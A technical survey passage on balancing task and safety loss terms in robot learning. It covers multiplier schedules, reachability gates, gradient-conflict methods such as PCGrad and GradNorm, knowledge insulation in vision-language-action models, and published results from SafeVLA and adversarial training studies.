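In the worked example of the multiplier update, an initial cost of 60 against a limit of 25 raised the multiplier by 1.75 in one step. With a starting limit of 55, the same cost raises it by only 0.25. The multiplier then has less far to fall when the policy improves, which should reduce the overshoot but also allow more violations early on. This prediction comes from the update rule. The multiplier comparisons in the previous section don't test it because they used fixed limits.

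The weight on a penalty for drifting from demonstrations usually changes in the other direction, decreasing during training. The penalty helps most at the start, when the robot can do little by itself, but later keeps the robot from improving on its demonstrators. A common schedule multiplies the weight by a constant $\rho$ below 1 at every iteration, so that $\beta_k = \beta_0\,\rho^k$. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues used this kind of geometric decay in DAPG (2017), which adds an imitation term to the reinforcement learning of a simulated robot hand. The hand learned tasks such as opening a door far faster than with reinforcement learning alone, which supports using demonstrations but not the decay in particular.

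As the imitation weight decays, the robot can lose safe behavior it learned from the demonstrations. In the earlier cup example with no vase penalty, a drift penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ kept the robot on the careful path around the table. If $\beta$ shrinks by 1% per iteration, it falls below 0.031 after 117 iterations, and reaching straight across then scores higher again. An engineer who relies on demonstrations for safe habits has to add an explicit safety term before those habits fade.

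### A reward that acts only near danger

All of these schedules apply the same weight in every state at a given point in training, so a robot in the middle of an empty room trains under the same weight as one beside a vase.

In *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023) add a reward that matters only in high-risk states. They first train a critic to predict the collisions of a robot moving at random among obstacles. They then train a recovery policy to choose the actions with the lowest predicted risk. Finally, they train a task policy to reach a target, and whenever the critic rates its proposed action as too risky, the robot takes the recovery policy's action instead.

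This override can leave the robot stuck. If an obstacle stands between the robot and its target, the task policy drives forward, the recovery policy backs away, and the robot shuttles back and forth at the edge of the risky zone. The added reward teaches the task policy to recover by itself:

$$b(s,a) = \alpha\, f\big(Q^c(s,a)\big)\,\langle a,\, a_{\text{rec}}\rangle$$

The function $f$ rises from 0 to 1 as the critic's forecast $Q^c$ rises, $\alpha$ sets the strength, and the last factor is the dot product of the robot's action with the recovery action. If $\alpha = 1$ and the two actions have length 1 and point in opposite directions, the robot's penalty is 0.9 where $f$ is 0.9, and 0.02 in the open, where $f$ might be 0.02.

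The researchers tested the trained task policies in a simulated navigation task with the override switched off:

| Training | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 22.1 | 15.84 |
| Override only | 23.7 | 8.00 |
| Override and added reward, $f$ a sigmoid | 22.2 | 4.32 |
| Override and added reward, $f$ a Gaussian up to the threshold | 22.6 | 5.80 |

With the sigmoid, the added reward cut the cost by 46% and the task reward by 6%. The added reward didn't replace the override during training, because the policy learned only gradually to recover and committed more violations in the meantime.

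The formula may have a loophole, because it gives a positive bonus for agreeing with the recovery action in a risky state. A robot could collect this bonus repeatedly by drifting towards an obstacle and backing off, like the bicycle that rode in circles. The lower costs suggest that this didn't happen on a large scale, but subtracting a constant so that the term is never positive would be a sensible precaution.

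Wang and colleagues also found that the critic trained on random movement worked better than the exact distance to the nearest obstacle, and much better than a critic trained on the recovery policy's own behaviour. One plausible reason is that a recovery policy escapes from most places near an obstacle, so its critic rates them as fairly safe, even though a policy heading for a target would crash there.

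### A multiplier for every state

A constrained method can make the same distinction by giving each state its own limit and its own multiplier. There are far too many states to store the multipliers in a list, so a network $\lambda(s)$ computes them:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\lambda(s)\,\big(F^{\pi}(s) - d\big)\Big]$$

$F^\pi(s)$ is the cost a critic predicts from state $s$ onwards. The multiplier should increase near hazards and stay close to zero away from them.

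Such networks tend to oscillate more than a single multiplier does. They have the same lag between the policy's behaviour and the penalty, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* identifies further causes in the network itself. Raising the output beside a vase also raises it in similar but safe states, so the robot may avoid a good path. Once the robot avoids the vase, the training data contain few states near it, and updates for other states can erase the penalty there, so the robot returns and hits the vase again. The size of each step is also hard to control, because a change to the network's parameters changes $\lambda(s)$ by different amounts in different states.

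The paper's method, ALaM, adds a penalty on the squared violation, which responds at once while the multiplier catches up. It also computes a target for each state and trains the network to match it:

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\big(0,\; \lambda(s) + \rho\,(F^{\pi}(s) - d)\big)$$

With $\rho = 2$ and $d = 0.1$, a state with a multiplier of 1 gets a target of 1.8 if its forecast cost is 0.5, and 0.8 if the forecast is 0. With a limit of zero, the target could never be lower than the current multiplier, just as a single multiplier could never fall. The factor $\rho$ grows by 1% whenever the average violation is above $1/\rho$, up to a maximum of 5.

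On eight simulated tasks with five training runs each, ALaM's learning curves were much steadier than those of an ordinary multiplier network, and its policies combined high reward with low cost. Training the network by the ordinary update instead of towards targets brought back some of the oscillation. The learned multipliers also make physical sense, since they increase around an obstacle as the robot speeds up and needs more room to brake. The proof of convergence assumes that reward and cost have a simple curved shape as functions of the policy, which is unlikely to hold for a camera-driven network.

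### Training through a gate

A gate takes this idea to its extreme, since the safety term has no influence in states judged safe and complete control elsewhere. *ShieldVLA* bases the judgement on reachability, the question of whether a robot can still stay safe from where it is. Leaving out discounting, the value of a state is:

$$V^{s}(s) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{t \ge 0}\,\ell(s_t)$$

This is the smallest future margin $\ell$ under the policy that makes this minimum as large as possible. Like the earlier forecast for the fast-moving gripper, it can be negative while the current margin is still wide.

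The critic $Q^s(o,a)$ estimates this value after action $a$, given the camera image $o$. For each image in training, the gate checks the policy's average action $\bar a(o)$ against a small threshold $\delta$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases}\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} & \text{if } Q^{s}(o,\bar a(o)) > \delta\\[2pt] -\beta\, Q^{s}(o,\bar a(o)) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the first case, the policy trains on the task reward alone. In the second, it trains only to change its action in the direction that raises the critic's forecast. The factor $\beta$ follows the usual multiplier update, bounded between 0.5 and 15, but affects only the unsafe cases. After training, the robot runs without the gate or the critic.

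The table gives results from five simulated environments. Each cell shows the share of runs that reached the goal without a violation, followed by the average cost per run. SafeVLA uses a single Lagrange multiplier, and VisionCBF is a learned safety filter.

| Environment | No safety term | SafeVLA | VisionCBF | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 0.08 / 45.7 | 0.22 / 2.66 | 0.18 / 1.31 | **0.32** / **1.30** |
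| Wheeled robot (TurtleBot) | 0.30 / 22.2 | 0.34 / 14.6 | 0.38 / 12.1 | **0.54** / **6.90** |
| Household navigation | 0.45 / 13.2 | 0.59 / 1.82 | 0.24 / **1.22** | **0.68** / 1.44 |
| Household fetching | 0.15 / 14.1 | 0.34 / 8.98 | 0.18 / 6.34 | **0.49** / **5.50** |
| Arm reaching past an obstacle | 0.10 / 45.0 | 0.34 / 13.4 | 0.29 / 6.80 | **0.45** / **3.50** |

The gate raised success and lowered cost relative to SafeVLA in all five comparisons. Success rose by 0.13 on average, as the paper's abstract states, but the abstract's 57% reduction in cost doesn't follow from these values. The five reductions range from 21% to 74% and average 47%, and comparing the summed costs gives 55%. Success rates varied by only 0.03–0.05 between three training runs of the gated method, but there is no such estimate for SafeVLA. On the wheeled robot and the arm, the cost stayed above the training limits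 of 3.0 and 2.0. Part of the wheeled robot's excess may come from test runs that could last four times as long as training runs.

### Gate against penalty

These comparisons change the critic and the gate together. To separate their effects, the researchers trained the wheeled robot with the same critic as a penalty, adding $\lambda \max(0, -Q^s)$ to the task loss.

| Wheeled robot navigation | Success | Cost |
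|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 0.34 | 14.6 |
| Reachability critic as a penalty | 0.33 | 7.80 |
| Reachability critic as a gate | 0.54 | 6.90 |

The critic seems to account for most of the reduction in cost, and the gate for the gain in success. With 200 test runs per method, a 21-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance in testing, though it was measured in one environment.

*ShieldVLA* credits the gate with freeing the policy from pressure to be cautious in safe states. The ablation doesn't really test that, because this penalty is also zero wherever the critic's forecast is positive. The two versions differ mainly in unsafe states, where the penalty version keeps rewarding progress towards the goal. Suppose the task reward pulls the gripper towards the vase with a strength of 3, and the safety term pulls it away with a strength of 1. With a weight of 2 on the safety term, the gripper still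 moves towards the vase. The gate removes the task reward's pull, so the direction no longer depends on the weight.

The policies also held up fairly well when the researchers changed the colours and lighting. With both changed, the wheeled robot's cost rose from 6.9 to 10.7, while SafeVLA's rose from 14.6 to 22.7. In household navigation, the gated policy's cost fell. The paper attributes this to the critic becoming more pessimistic in unfamiliar scenes and the gate switching on earlier. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a policy that runs without a gate after training.

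### What a gate depends on

A gate makes the critic's errors matter more. If the critic wrongly rates a state as safe, the policy gets no safety signal there, whereas an ordinary collision penalty would still register the crash. If the critic is too pessimistic, the robot stops learning its task in places where it could work safely. For the robot arm, the researchers trained two critics and used the lower of the two forecasts, because overestimating safety does the most damage.

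The threshold $\delta$ provides some protection, as a sweep with the simulated car shows:

| Threshold $\delta$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Cost | 4.24 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.08 |

Moving the threshold from 0 to 0.05 cut the cost by four fifths without reducing success, which is what we would expect if the critic is often slightly wrong near the boundary. At 0.20, the setting for the main results, success fell to 0.37. (The main table has 0.32 for the same setting, a difference within the variation between training runs.)

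The critic also needs enough experience near the boundary between safe and unsafe states. A memory of past steps helps because it lets the critic train on rare accidents many times. For the wheeled robot, this memory holds 500,000 of the 12 million steps. If the oldest steps are discarded first, then once the robot rarely has accidents, new steps will eventually replace most of the recorded ones, and the critic's estimate of the boundary may drift. *ShieldVLA* acknowledges that where unsafe events are very rare from the start, the threshold in effect has to be tuned by hand. A gated policy is also likely to spend much of its time near the boundary if the shortest route runs close to a hazard, because only the task reward guides it until it reaches the threshold.

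## When the terms pull the network in different directions

Most methods add the task and safety terms together instead of using a gate, so all the terms act on the same parameters at once. Each term has its own gradient, a list of numbers for how fast the term's loss rises as each parameter increases. Each training step moves the parameters slightly in the direction opposite to the sum of these gradients.

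The cosine of the angle between two gradients measures how well they agree:

$$\cos\phi = \frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{task}}\|\,\|g_{\text{safe}}\|}$$

When the cosine between the two terms' gradients is 1, both losses fall fastest in the same direction. At 0, a small gradient step for one term leaves the other loss unchanged. Below 0, the gradients conflict, and a small step for one term alone raises the other loss.

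Two parameters are enough to show the problem. Let the task gradient be $(1, 0)$ and the safety gradient $(-0.5, 0.5)$. Their cosine is about −0.71 and their sum is $(0.5, 0.5)$. A step of size $\eta$ against a combined gradient $g$ changes each loss by about $-\eta\, g_i \cdot g$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of that loss. If $g$ is the plain sum, the task loss falls by about $0.5\eta$, half as much as it would without the safety term, and the safety loss stays about the same.

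### Projecting out the conflict

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a correction called PCGrad. When two gradients have a negative cosine, PCGrad removes from each one the part that opposes the other:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j$$

In the example, the task gradient becomes $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the safety gradient becomes $(0, 0.5)$. Their sum, $(0.5, 1.0)$, lowers the task loss as fast as the plain sum did and now also lowers the safety loss. With more than two terms, PCGrad goes through the pairs in random order.

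According to Yu and colleagues, conflicting gradients harm training when one is much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. A step then lowers the dominant term less, and raises the other term more, than their gradients predict. Conflict alone does no harm, they argue, because the plain sum of the gradients is still the right direction for lowering the total loss.

When two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, PCGrad projects both to zero and training stops, even if one gradient is much larger. Yu and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because gradients from small batches of data are noisy.

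The relative size of the gradients still matters with PCGrad. *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, shows that PCGrad lowers both conflicting losses but lowers the one with the larger gradient faster. Each loss falls in proportion to the square of its gradient's length, so if the task gradient is ten times as long as the safety gradient, the task loss falls a hundred times as fast. Engineers who use PCGrad therefore still need to scale the terms sensibly.

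### Choosing which term gives way

PCGrad adjusts both gradients, but other rules protect one of them. The table shows how much each loss changes per unit of step size under five rules, using the same example for each.

| Rule | Combined gradient | Task loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0 |
| PCGrad | (0.5, 1.0) | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Project only the safety gradient | (1.0, 0.5) | −1.0 | +0.25 |
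| Project only the task gradient | (0, 1.0) | 0 | −0.5 |
| Drop the safety gradient | (1.0, 0) | −1.0 | +0.5 |

*Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) proposed the rule in the last row for auxiliary losses. At each step, training uses the auxiliary gradient if its cosine with the main gradient is at least zero and ignores it otherwise. The paper proves that the main loss still converges if the steps are small enough, but not that it converges faster. The cosine is noisy. In one image-classification test with an unhelpful auxiliary task, the rule took about 15,000 steps to start blocking that task's gradient.

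Du and colleagues assume that only the main task matters, which makes sense for an auxiliary loss. If the task were the main objective and safety the auxiliary term, their rule would switch off the safety term whenever the two conflicted.

Projecting only the added term's gradient, as Wang and colleagues do with their attention loss, is a milder version of the same choice. That seems reasonable for a proxy such as attention, but when the added term is a safety term, the safety loss can still rise, as the third row of the table shows. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise points out that the average of a reward gradient and a projected cost gradient can still conflict with the original cost gradient.

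### Weights that adjust themselves

Two other well-known methods adjust the weight of each loss term rather than the direction of its gradient. Both come from computer vision, where one network may predict the type and distance of the object at each pixel.

Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, treat each loss as a measurement with its own level of noise, $\sigma_i$. For two squared-error losses, the total follows from the formula for a bell curve:

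$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2\sigma_1^2}\mathcal{L}_1 + \frac{1}{2\sigma_2^2}\mathcal{L}_2 + \log\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

Training adjusts the noise levels along with the network. A noisier term gets a lower weight, and the logarithm keeps the noise levels from growing without limit. On small street images, the learned weights gave a depth error of 0.533 pixels, compared with 0.573 for the best fixed weights Kendall and colleagues tried.

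For any given loss, the total is lowest when $\sigma_i^2 = \mathcal{L}_i$, which makes the weight $1/(2\mathcal{L}_i)$. An imitation loss of 0.5 then gets a weight of 1, and a safety loss of 0.01 gets a weight of 50. If the robot became dangerous and its safety loss rose to 2, the weight would fall to 0.25, whereas a Lagrange multiplier would rise. Since a collision loss is zero for most careful driving, its weight could grow very large.

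Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, observed this kind of runaway growth in their own tests of uncertainty weighting. Training started fast and then deteriorated. Their alternative, GradNorm, aims to make all the terms improve at similar rates. At each step it does the following:

1. Measure the length of each term's weighted gradient, usually at the last layer that the terms share, and take the average.
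2. Divide each loss by its value at the start of training, to see how far it has fallen.
3. Divide that ratio by the average ratio, which gives a number $r_i$ above 1 for terms that are lagging behind.
4. Set a target length for each gradient, equal to the average length times $r_i^{\alpha}$, where the engineer chooses $\alpha$.
5. Move each weight a little towards its target, then rescale the weights so that their sum stays constant.

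Suppose the imitation gradient has length 4 and the safety gradient has length 1, so the average is 2.5. The imitation loss has fallen to 20% of its starting value and the safety loss to 60%, which gives $r$ values of 0.5 and 1.5. With $\alpha = 1$, the target gradient lengths are 1.25 and 3.75, so the imitation weight falls and the safety weight rises.

Neither method has an input for how much a broken vase matters. GradNorm would lower the weight on a collision term that improved quickly, even if the remaining collisions were serious. A term that starts at zero would also cause a division by zero in step 2.

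### The case for fixed weights

Two studies questioned whether these specialised methods are worth using. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, gave every loss a weight of 1 and applied standard techniques against overfitting. None of the specialised methods consistently did better. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, instead tried many fixed weights and plotted the resulting trade-offs.

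Kurin and colleagues' tests included Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. PCGrad had originally solved all ten tasks in one Meta-World set, while a single policy trained without it failed to learn half of them. That advantage disappeared when Kurin and colleagues improved plain training by normalising the rewards, enlarging the memory of past steps and penalising large network weights. On the set of 50 tasks, one run took about 15 hours with the tasks weighted equally and more than a week with PCGrad.

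They also proved that PCGrad is equivalent to rescaling the losses at every step. In the example above, $(0.5, 1.0)$ is 1.5 times the task gradient plus 2 times the safety gradient, so a fixed safety weight of 1.33 and a step 1.5 times as long would have produced the same update.

The rescaling could still be useful if the best weights changed a lot during training. Xin and colleagues checked this with models that translate English into both French and Chinese. The weights implied by PCGrad, GradNorm and two similar methods barely changed in most runs, and every method tested ended up on the same trade-off curve that fixed weights produced. Computing separate gradients slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. Using the extra computing time for a larger model instead improved translation into both languages.

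In the GradNorm paper, a network with static weights derived from GradNorm performed about as well as the fully adaptive version on indoor scenes. Its depth error was slightly higher, and its errors on the other two tasks were slightly lower.

The main theoretical objection to fixed weights is that they can't reach every good trade-off. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) gives a small example with a concave Pareto front, where 100 runs with evenly spaced weights reached only the two extremes. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that even linear models can have trade-offs that can't be reached with any fixed weights, if the model is too small to fit every task.

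The cup-fetching robot shows how this can happen. Going around the table delivers 90 cups and breaks 2 vases per hundred runs. Suppose another policy delivers 40 cups and breaks 1 vase. It scores higher than going around only if a vase counts for more than 50 cups. But once a vase counts for more than 40 cups, it scores lower than staying parked, which delivers nothing and breaks nothing, so no weight selects it. This may not be a loss, because a robot that went around in half its runs and stayed parked in the others would deliver 45 cups and also break 1 vase.

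The case for fixed weights seems fairly strong for safety terms. Sweeping the weights takes many runs, but it also produces the trade-offs someone has to choose from anyway. The main gap in the evidence is that neither 2022 study included a safety term. Their losses were for separate tasks of roughly equal importance.

### Tests on robot policies

More recent robot experiments give mixed results. Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, trained policies on 50 manipulation tasks at once, using object positions instead of images:

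| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | 63.3% |
| PCGrad | 59.7% |
| CAGrad, another gradient-combining method | 67.7% |
| FAMO, which adapts weights without separate gradients | 74.5% |
| Plain sum, separate output layer for each task | 74.0% |
| Plain sum, no critic | 74.5% |

The paper's PCGrad result doesn't support its conclusion that resolving gradient conflicts consistently helps. Joshi and colleagues found that the gradients conflicted mainly in the critic and not in the policy, which may explain why removing the critic helped as much as the best weighting method.

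*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd et al., 2025) more directly addresses the problem of adding penalties to a task. The method computes a gradient for each reward term and projects the gradients of penalties, such as those on motor torque and joint limits, so that they no longer oppose the task's gradient. It earned more reward than ordinary PPO on 10 of 13 standard tasks, with an average gain of 4.6%. On the nine tasks with the fewest conflicts, the two methods differed by at most 2.4%. On the task with the most conflicts, the gain was 34%, although results varied widely between runs.

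The gain was much larger, at 80%, on a humanoid running task to which the researchers had added new style goals. They think this is because engineers had already tuned the rewards of the standard tasks extensively for PPO. If so, the result is compatible with the case for fixed weights, since the method helped most where nobody had tuned them. Giving the task priority was also essential on the new tasks, where the average gain of 41% became a loss of 17% without it. These figures are total rewards, so they don't measure whether the robots exceeded their joint limits more often. A safety engineer would probably want those limits to take priority over the task.

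In VLAs, the evidence concerns auxiliary losses. *ATI-VLA* (2026) measured an average cosine of −0.29 between the gradients of a loss for predicting the future and the action loss. PCGrad raised the cosine to −0.09 and improved performance, but training in two stages, with only the action loss in the second, worked best. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) added a loss on the policy's attention and had to project its gradient in 11,152 of 20,000 steps. That count alone is weak evidence of conflict, because two unrelated gradients would have a negative cosine about half the time. The total loss also spiked without the projection, which is better evidence.

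A small fixed weight on the auxiliary terms may avoid much of the conflict between terms. In *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* (2026), the largest of three weights gave the worst results for every auxiliary target. In *Dynin-Robotics* (2026), doubling the auxiliary weights cut success from 49.6% to 38.1%, while halving them made almost no difference.

### Keeping a gradient out of the shared layers

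An engineer can also prevent a conflict by stopping one term's gradient before it reaches the shared layers. The best-known version in VLAs is "knowledge insulation", from *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). It is used in VLAs that have a separate action expert for movements, and it stops the expert's gradients from reaching the larger vision-language model. The expert's weights start out random, so its early gradients can damage what the larger model has already learned.

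The method places a stop-gradient operator, written sg, where the action expert reads from the larger model:

$$\text{sg}(x) = x, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \text{sg}(x)}{\partial x} = 0$$

The information from the vision-language model passes through unchanged, but training treats it as a constant, so the gradient of the movement loss on that model is exactly zero, as *FineART* (2026) shows for its own VLA. The vision-language model still has to learn what matters for movement, so it trains separately to predict actions as discrete tokens, much as it predicts words. The original paper calls insulation sensible only when the model also trains this way.

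Insulation can help a robot follow instructions. *LabVLA* (2026), a model for laboratory robots, uses it because training the vision-language model directly on the movement loss made the robot worse at following language and locating rare instruments. But *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (2026) points out that the original experiments on insulation never tested it without the action tokens. In its own tests, the effect of letting the action expert's gradients reach the vision-language model depended on whether that model also trained on those tokens.

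If a collision term depends on the action expert's planned movement, the stop-gradient used for insulation also blocks that term's gradient from reaching the vision-language model. The action expert can still learn to steer around a vase that the vision-language model already represents well, but the term can't train that model to detect a clear glass it currently misses. The engineer would have to train the vision-language model on hazards directly, for example by having it name nearby fragile objects.

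### The same term with different inputs

Whether a term helps can also depend on the robot's sensors. *Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* (2022) used an evolutionary algorithm to search a space of $7.5 \times 10^{20}$ possible auxiliary losses. Each round trained policies with 100 candidate losses, kept the best quarter and altered them to produce the next round. The researchers then compared the average score of losses that contained a given ingredient with that of losses that didn't.

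One component was state reconstruction, which requires the network to recover its own summary of the current state. The table shows the associated change in score on tasks with a maximum score of 1,000.

| Input | Task | Change with state reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Cheetah running | +42 |
| Camera images | Arm reaching | +71 |
| Camera images | Walking | +14 (not significant) |
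| Positions and speeds | Cheetah running | −50 |
| Positions and speeds | Hopping | −26 |
| Positions and speeds | Four-legged running | −82 |

The cheetah task was tested with both images and numerical inputs, and the effect had opposite signs in the two cases. But the images may not be the direct cause. The researchers cropped them at random during training, which they think forced the network to extract meaningful features, and they did nothing similar with the numerical inputs. The comparison is also only a correlation across the losses that the search happened to try, each with a single training run.

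Still, a term tuned on a simulator's exact positions may not work the same way with a camera. Repeating the search for every new robot would take a lot of computing time, since the image search had a budget of 16,000 GPU hours for each of its three tasks. The winning loss as a whole did transfer fairly well. The researchers had found it using images, but it beat the competing methods on 12 of 18 tasks with numerical inputs, and a new search on numerical inputs raised that to 16.

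## What the added terms do to task performance

Some safety terms have greatly reduced a robot's task performance, some have left it unchanged, and a few seem to have improved it. These differences are partly real and partly a result of how researchers set up the comparison.

### A fair comparison

A fair test of an added term compares two policies that start from the same network and train on the same data for the same number of steps, with only that term changed. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the method for making VLAs safer mentioned earlier as a baseline, started from a network trained by imitation, which found a requested object in 43% of test runs. Reinforcement learning with a safety cost raised that to 86.5%, but reinforcement learning on the task alone reached 82.2%. The safety cost can therefore explain only 4.3 of the 43.5 points gained.

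A gap of 4.3 points may also be due to chance. With 200 test runs per policy and success rates near 84%, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points, so chance is a reasonable explanation until the gap reaches about seven points. More test runs shrink this error, but to account for variation between training runs, researchers have to train each method several times with different random seeds.

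The test also needs a range of weights on the safety term. Someone who tried only a weight high enough to keep the cup-fetching robot from moving would conclude that safety terms in general ruin performance.

### What counts as success

Changing the definition of success can reverse the result. The table shows results under two definitions for the cup-fetching robot, which breaks 30 vases per hundred runs when it reaches straight across and 2 when it goes around.

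| Policy | Runs that deliver the cup | Runs that deliver it and break nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 95 | 65–70 |
| Going around | 90 | 88–90 |

The careful robot is 5 points worse if any delivered cup counts as a success, but 18 to 25 points better if a broken vase makes the run a failure. The second column has ranges because some vases may break in runs that fail anyway.

Published studies define success in two ways. Zhang and colleagues count a completed task as a success even if the robot hit something on the way, and report the safety cost separately. *ShieldVLA* counts only completions without a violation, and in its household navigation test a SafeVLA policy scored 0.59, far below the 0.865 in the original paper. The two setups may differ in other ways too, but a reader who compared the scores directly would badly misjudge the method.

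Some driving studies define failure only as a collision or leaving the road, so a car that barely moves can have an excellent record. Counting any safety violation as a failure also has a drawback, since it treats a nudged book and a smashed vase alike. It is best to report the share of tasks completed, the share completed safely and the average safety cost.

### SafeVLA's results

SafeVLA trains a simulated household robot that receives images from two colour cameras and a written instruction. It chooses among 20 actions, such as driving 20 centimetres or closing the gripper, and has at most 600 steps. The simulator counts five kinds of hazard:

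- The robot hits something in a tight corner, often repeatedly.
- It hits an object that it saw earlier but that is now out of view.
- It disturbs an object in a crowded group, such as a shelf of glasses.
- It knocks over something unstable, such as a knife on the edge of a table. The simulator finds these objects by giving everything a tiny push and checking what moves.
- It touches dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove.

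Every violation adds 1 to the cost, regardless of severity. If a hazard unfolds over several steps, the cost falls on the last one. A Lagrange multiplier keeps the average cost under a limit, which Zhang and colleagues set at 20% of the cost reached by FLaRe, an earlier method that fine-tunes the same starting network with only a task reward. On the object-finding task, FLaRe's cost was about 11.6 at the end of training, so the limit was 2.3.

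The table gives the success rate and then the average cost per run, in houses that the robots had not trained in.

| Training | Finding an object | Picking one up | Finding and fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.430 / 13.5 | 0.860 / 10.3 | 0.140 / 14.0 |
| Task reward only (FLaRe) | 0.822 / 12.4 | 0.912 / 7.1 | 0.605 / 43.4 |
| Task reward and fixed penalty | 0.750 / 4.8 | 0.918 / 7.5 | 0.450 / 18.2 |
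| Task reward and multiplier (SafeVLA) | **0.865** / **1.9** | **0.928** / **0.4** | **0.637** / **8.1** |

The paper's headline results are a cost 83.58% lower and a success rate 3.85% higher than FLaRe's, both in relative terms. The cost figure compares totals over the three tasks, so it mostly reflects fetching, which accounts for more than two thirds of FLaRe's total. The success rate rises by about three percentage points.

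A three-point difference could be due to chance, since each method had only 543 test runs and the table omits the variation between training runs. But Zhang and colleagues also tried two other rules for adjusting the multiplier, one of them PID control. Across the three rules and three tasks, success was higher than FLaRe's in eight of nine cases. The exception was PID control on the picking-up task, where the success rate was 0.862 against FLaRe's 0.912. The nine comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse the same three FLaRe results. I think they are fairly good evidence that the limit did not reduce success, but weak evidence that it raised it.

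The fixed penalty did much worse. Success fell by 7 points on finding an object and 15 on fetching one, and the penalty did not even lower the cost on picking one up. These results come from a single weight, but Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with other fixed weights, and none that met the cost limit succeeded as often as the policy with the multiplier.

Another experiment varied the cost limit on the task of finding an object, setting it to 10%, 20% and 50% of FLaRe's cost. Stricter limits gave lower costs, and the strictest may have slightly lowered task success.

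The training scenes mattered at least as much as the method. When the researchers trained with the same multiplier in one-room homes without the hazards, success fell from 0.865 to 0.645 and the safety cost rose from 1.9 to 5.0, slightly above the fixed penalty's cost. A robot that rarely meets a hazard in training gets little signal from the safety cost. Success may have fallen simply because a robot trained in single rooms gets no practice at searching a whole house.

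The safety cost may have made the policy more robust. When the researchers replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, FLaRe's success at finding objects fell by 25 points and SafeVLA's by 12. In unfamiliar types of building, such as shops and offices, the two succeeded about equally often (37% and 39%), but FLaRe's safety cost was ten times as high. The paper also describes a real two-armed robot that avoided obstacles while picking things up, but gives no success counts.

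### Guarding against the worst case

The clearest losses come from training a network to behave safely on every input in a large set, including inputs it may never meet. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, built a wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about a metre. One network turns 541 laser distance readings into one of seven movements. To stop it from driving into things, they added a second term to the loss:

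$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\,\max_{x \in D_j}\, \ell\big(z_j, f(x)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary error on recorded readings $x_i$ with correct movements $y_i$. Each $D_j$ is a set of readings with an obstacle close ahead at a particular angle, and $z_j$ stands for the allowed movements, which are all those that don't go forward. The maximum is the network's worst error on any reading in the set. Training lowers an upper bound on this error until the bound is below a threshold, which guarantees safe behaviour on the whole set. The term with the maximum therefore works more like a hard limit than a penalty.

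Lechner and colleagues tested four versions on the real robot, in seven scenarios such as driving around a table or through a narrow hallway.

| Readings that forbid driving forward | Accuracy on held-out recordings | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Three neighbouring readings under 20 cm, the rest under 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| One reading under 20 cm, the rest under 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
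| One reading under 20 cm, the rest under 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

Each row keeps the restrictions of the row above it and adds more. With those in the last row, the network could no longer fit its training data, reaching only 57% accuracy. In the two middle rows, every failure happened while the robot was driving forward in situations close to those where the term forbids driving forward.

The safety term did improve safety. The researchers constructed a set of sensor readings that made the ordinary network drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. Nothing like this occurred in the seven scenarios, so the test measured only the loss in task performance.

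The same robot used a second network to recognise hand gestures in camera images. The researchers trained this network adversarially, altering each training image by tiny amounts chosen to cause the largest error. Training with changes of at most one brightness step out of 256 per pixel left the number of misread gestures at 2 over the seven scenarios. Training with changes of up to two steps, which people still can't see, raised it to 18.

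In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained 456 models to test whether newer training methods and larger networks had solved the problem. In a driving simulator, most networks with ordinary training completed all 200 runs in familiar weather without leaving the road. With strong adversarial training, no network drove safely. Adversarial training also made driving worse in autumn and at night, conditions missing from the training data, where extra robustness might have helped.

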